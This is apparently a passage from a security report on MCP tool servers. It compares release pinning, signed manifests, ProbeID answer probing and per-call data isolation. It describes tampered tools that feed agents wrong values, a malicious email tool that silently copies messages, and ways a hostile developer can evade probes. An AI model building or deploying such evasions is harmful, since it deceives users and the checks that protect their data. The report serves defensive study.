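Exact pinning was just as safe, so the source code analysis only saved three approvals. That was half of the calls because Kim and Kang chose half of them to be harmless on the older release, so it doesn't predict how many approvals the analysis would save in real use. An operator whose users can easily repeat a refused call could skip step 5 and keep most of the benefit.

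The profiles also take work to write and maintain. Kim and Kang wrote four, each for a single path through one server's code. The profiles handled 29 of 32 official releases without edits. The other three came after DBHub's developers had moved the relevant code, and the software passed them to a person for review. On a single machine, attaching and checking the credentials added about 0.03 milliseconds per call. With the gateway spread over several machines, these steps added about 10 milliseconds, and under heavy load the system handled 63% as many requests as an unprotected one.

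The main obstacle for a customer is how much work the method requires from the server's operator. The operator must run the gateway and its registry, keep old releases available until pending calls finish, and freeze feature flags into signed snapshots. The manifest must also include everything that can change what a call does, including the versions of outside services. If the operator leaves out a setting, a change to it goes undetected.

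The ticketing company couldn't introduce any of this by itself, and few vendors are likely to offer it soon, because it uses an experimental addition to MCP's metadata fields. It also wouldn't protect the company from the vendor, since Kim and Kang assume an attacker may interfere with routing and updates but can't forge the signed records. ETDI's hash of an API contract has a similar weakness.

### Comparing answers with earlier ones

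A customer can check some behaviour without the operator's help by sending a tool test inputs, or probes, and comparing the answers with earlier ones. ProbeID, by Chen and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. At approval, it generates inputs that fit the tool's schema, such as the smallest and largest allowed numbers. It sends up to 512 of them and stores the answers, leaving out fields that normally vary, such as timestamps.
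2. At a later check, it secretly picks *m* of these inputs at random and sends them again.
3. It gives each new answer a difference score between 0 (same) and 1 (completely different), and calculates the average, *D*.
4. It accepts the tool if

*D* ≤ *s* + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*m*)

Here *s* is how much the tool's own answers differed when ProbeID repeated the inputs at approval, and δ is the accepted probability of error, which Chen and colleagues set at 5%. Otherwise ProbeID abstains, leaving the decision to confirm the tool to a person or another check. When several servers offer tools with the same description, ProbeID chooses the one whose answers differ least on average from the stored answers. It abstains if that difference is still too large or if the two best candidates are too close to tell apart.

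#### How many probes are enough

Suppose that a vendor changes `search_tickets` so that 5% of possible inputs give a different answer. If the host draws *m* inputs at random, the probability that all of them miss the change is

(1 − 0.05)^*m*

For 32 probes this is about 19%, and for 64 about 4%. The host would need 90 probes to bring it below 1%.

These figures assume that the host refuses the tool after a single different answer, but ProbeID's rule is more lenient. For a tool that always repeats its answers exactly, *s* is 0, and with 32 probes the rule accepts an average difference of up to 0.24. One completely different answer among 32 gives an average of 0.03. Even with all 512 inputs, the limit is 0.06, so ProbeID would usually accept a change that affects 5% of inputs. When Chen and colleagues tested 22 local tools with changes to one input in 20, ProbeID accepted 14 of the changes.

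The tolerance exists because some legitimate tools give different answers to the same input. In a survey of published servers, Chen and colleagues found that 16 of 59 tools did so on successive calls. A host that refused every difference would constantly block these tools. Zero tolerance is better for tools whose answers are stable. Chen and colleagues later added a stricter test that caught more small changes, though they designed it after seeing the earlier results.

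#### What changed in eleven weeks

Chen and colleagues installed 16 MCP servers at exact versions and sent the same inputs to the 59 tools eleven times over 77 days. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although no server's version number changed.

| Tools | What changed | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Forecasts and readings | New weather data |
| One tool that recommends AWS documentation | The difference score rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 by day 55 | The documentation service that the tool queries |
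| Two file tools and one tool from a reference server | Wording of error messages | A reinstallation that probably brought in a different version of a library |

Chen and colleagues found no sign of malice in any of these changes. The weather tools were working as intended, and a reworded error message rarely matters. The survey does not estimate how often servers change in ways that could harm anyone.

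Chen and colleagues applied a 32-probe check to the last set of answers, and it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had just one recorded input each, too few for the rule to refuse anything. The fourth tool's answers varied too much.

The ticketing company would have the weather problem with `search_tickets`, whose answers change whenever a customer opens a ticket. The company could ask the vendor for a test project with fixed contents and send probes only to that project.

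#### Wrong answers in an agent's work

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the check protects an agent. They took 16 tasks from an existing benchmark and replaced the servers with altered versions that kept the tool definitions but returned some wrong values. They repeated each call on the genuine server and compared the results to find the wrong values.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
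| Tasks that received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Wrong answers among the calls they could compare | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

The number of affected tasks was the same in all three repetitions of the whole experiment. With the genuine servers, ProbeID refused no calls. The benchmark's score did not reflect the wrong values, since it counted every task as a success in every condition.

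The remaining wrong answers all came from two tools. The first calculates the determinant of a stored array, which the caller identifies by name. ProbeID generated names that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered tools both returned a message that the array couldn't be found. The second tool converts units in batches. Its schema allowed only seven distinct probes, and none of them triggered the changed behavior. More probes of the same kind would not have helped with either tool.

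ProbeID made about 500 test calls each time it checked a tool. In one run with the genuine servers, it made 135,111 test calls, while the agent made 1,417 calls. A simpler comparison, which counted any difference in an answer as a complete mismatch, used only 8,412 test calls with the altered servers and left eight tasks affected. Chen and colleagues chose that setting after seeing earlier results, but the lower count suggests that most of the 135,111 calls were unnecessary for tools with stable answers.

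### Side effects and the danger of probing

Comparing answers can't reveal an action that leaves the answer unchanged. A probe of `postmark-mcp` would have returned the same confirmation whether or not the email also went to the hidden recipient. To find the extra address, a tester would have to run the release against an imitation of Postmark's service and inspect the requests the release sent. Kim and Kang used this method to record what the GitHub and Azure servers tried to create. It works for a local server, but nobody outside the vendor can see which requests a remote server sends to other services.

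A hostile developer can also make the harmful behaviour rare, for example by limiting it to one customer, so that the probes never trigger it. Choosing the probe inputs secretly makes evading the probes harder, because the developer has to guess which inputs the host will use. But if the host sends the whole stored set at every check, the developer can record those inputs when they reach the server and make it answer them correctly from then on.

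The probes can cause damage. A test call to `delete_ticket` deletes a ticket, and one to the new `export_records` could email a project's history to the address in `send_to`. Since the server supplies the read-only labels, a host needs its own list of tools that are safe to probe, like the one Chen and colleagues made for their survey.

Tools that store data can also give confusing results. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that added one on every call, so the same input never gave the same answer twice. ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. With a fresh copy of the server for each set of probes, it identified the correct tool every time. In this setup, it also caught a storage tool that silently ignored updates and a tool that accepted invalid access tokens. It would have missed a tool that rejected the test tokens but accepted one secret token known to the attacker.

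For a local server, the company can send probes to a disposable copy with invented data. For a remote server, the company needs a test account from the operator. A test account prevents accidents, but a hostile operator could run the approved code for that account and different code for everyone else.

### What a signature leaves open

A signature can prove who published a file, but not what the file does. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) wrote 52 releases for five MCP servers that did their advertised jobs and carried valid signatures but contained hidden code. They ran 51 attack cases three times each (153 runs) and counted the runs in which protected data reached someone not allowed to see it.

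Checking the signature and the publisher's key left 114 runs with a disclosure. Labelling the tools' results by sensitivity and limiting the files and network addresses the tools could use reduced this to 51. The researchers found no disclosures with their own method, which isolates data for each call.

The method runs each call in one or more disposable copies of the server, made from a clean process that has loaded the server's code but has never held user data. Each copy receives only data that may be sent to the destination of its output, and the system deletes the copy after the call. Hidden code can still run, but it has no other data to leak.

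Most calls in the test needed only one copy and took 10 to 49 milliseconds. Four existing MCP servers returned their usual results in 780 calls, except for the current time.

The result of 0 in 153 is encouraging, but the researchers wrote both the attacks and the detector that counted the leaks. They also prove that the method prevents such disclosures, provided that the copies are properly confined and the clean process holds no user data. The proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. A company would have to label its data correctly and decide what each destination may see. The prototype runs Python servers on Linux, and the method can't copy a remote server because the customer doesn't have its code.

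Isolating data would probably not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because an email tool needs the whole message and the hidden copy left through the same service as the real one. Aun and colleagues say their protection does not cover harmful commands sent to a permitted service. A separate program would have detected the extra address if it had compared the recipients in each outgoing request with those the user had approved.

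### Pinning releases or checking behaviour

Pinning a release prevents code changes, including those whose effects never appear in an answer. Probing looks for changed answers whatever the cause, including a change in an outside service. The known cases show little overlap between the changes these two methods address.

| Case | Definition digest | Pinned files and dependencies | Comparing answers |
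|---|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 | Almost certainly no change | Prevented if the user had pinned 1.0.15 | No difference |
| Return to the older Git or DBHub release | No change | Prevented if the user had pinned the newer release | A difference only if a probe resembles the dangerous call |
| Return to GitHub's v1.3.0 | Changed, but pending calls can still go through | Prevented if the user had pinned v1.4.0 | A difference only if a test creates a repository |
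| AWS documentation tool | No change | Not prevented, because the change was probably in an outside service | A clear difference after some weeks |
| New wording of error messages | No change | Prevented if the pin covers the dependencies | A clear difference |

Pinning also keeps existing flaws in place. A company that pinned the Git server at 2025.11.25 and never reviewed the pin would avoid the risk of a flawed update but keep a known security hole. Someone therefore has to follow security notices for every pinned server and test a new release before updating the pin.

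Pinning is possible only when the company controls the files. The choice between a local and a remote server therefore decides which controls are available:

| Control | Local server | Remote server | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning a release | The company keeps the approved files | The operator chooses what runs | The pinned release is harmful or has a flaw |
| Signed releases | The host checks who published the files | The customer never receives the files | The publisher signs harmful code |
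| Operator attestation | Seldom needed, since the company can hash the files itself | The operator states which release answers a call | The statement is false or incomplete |
| Probing | Safe in a disposable copy | Needs a test account from the operator | The change has no visible effect on the answers |
| Limiting data and permissions | Covers files, network access, credentials and the data in each call | Covers the data sent and the access token | The tool misuses data that it needs |

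Operator attestation, in the form of Kim and Kang's signed manifest, is the only control in the table that addresses which code runs on a remote server. Remote attestation can support the operator's statement by using special hardware to sign a measurement of the software on the machine. Kim and Kang suggest adding it but did not test it. The customer would still need to know what the measured software does.

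If the ticketing vendor offered a local version of its server, the company could pin it, keep it away from other files and inspect its outgoing requests, but would have to install security fixes itself. With the remote version, the vendor can replace the code without changing the server's address, whereas the registry servers that moved to another host changed theirs.

The vendor already stores the company's tickets, so hostile code on its machines could take them without a tool call. The company can limit the other risks. It can withhold the `tickets:delete` permission from support staff and show them the full arguments of every export before it runs. It can also keep confidential material from other systems out of conversations that use the ticketing tools, so that neither the model nor a changed tool can send it to the vendor.
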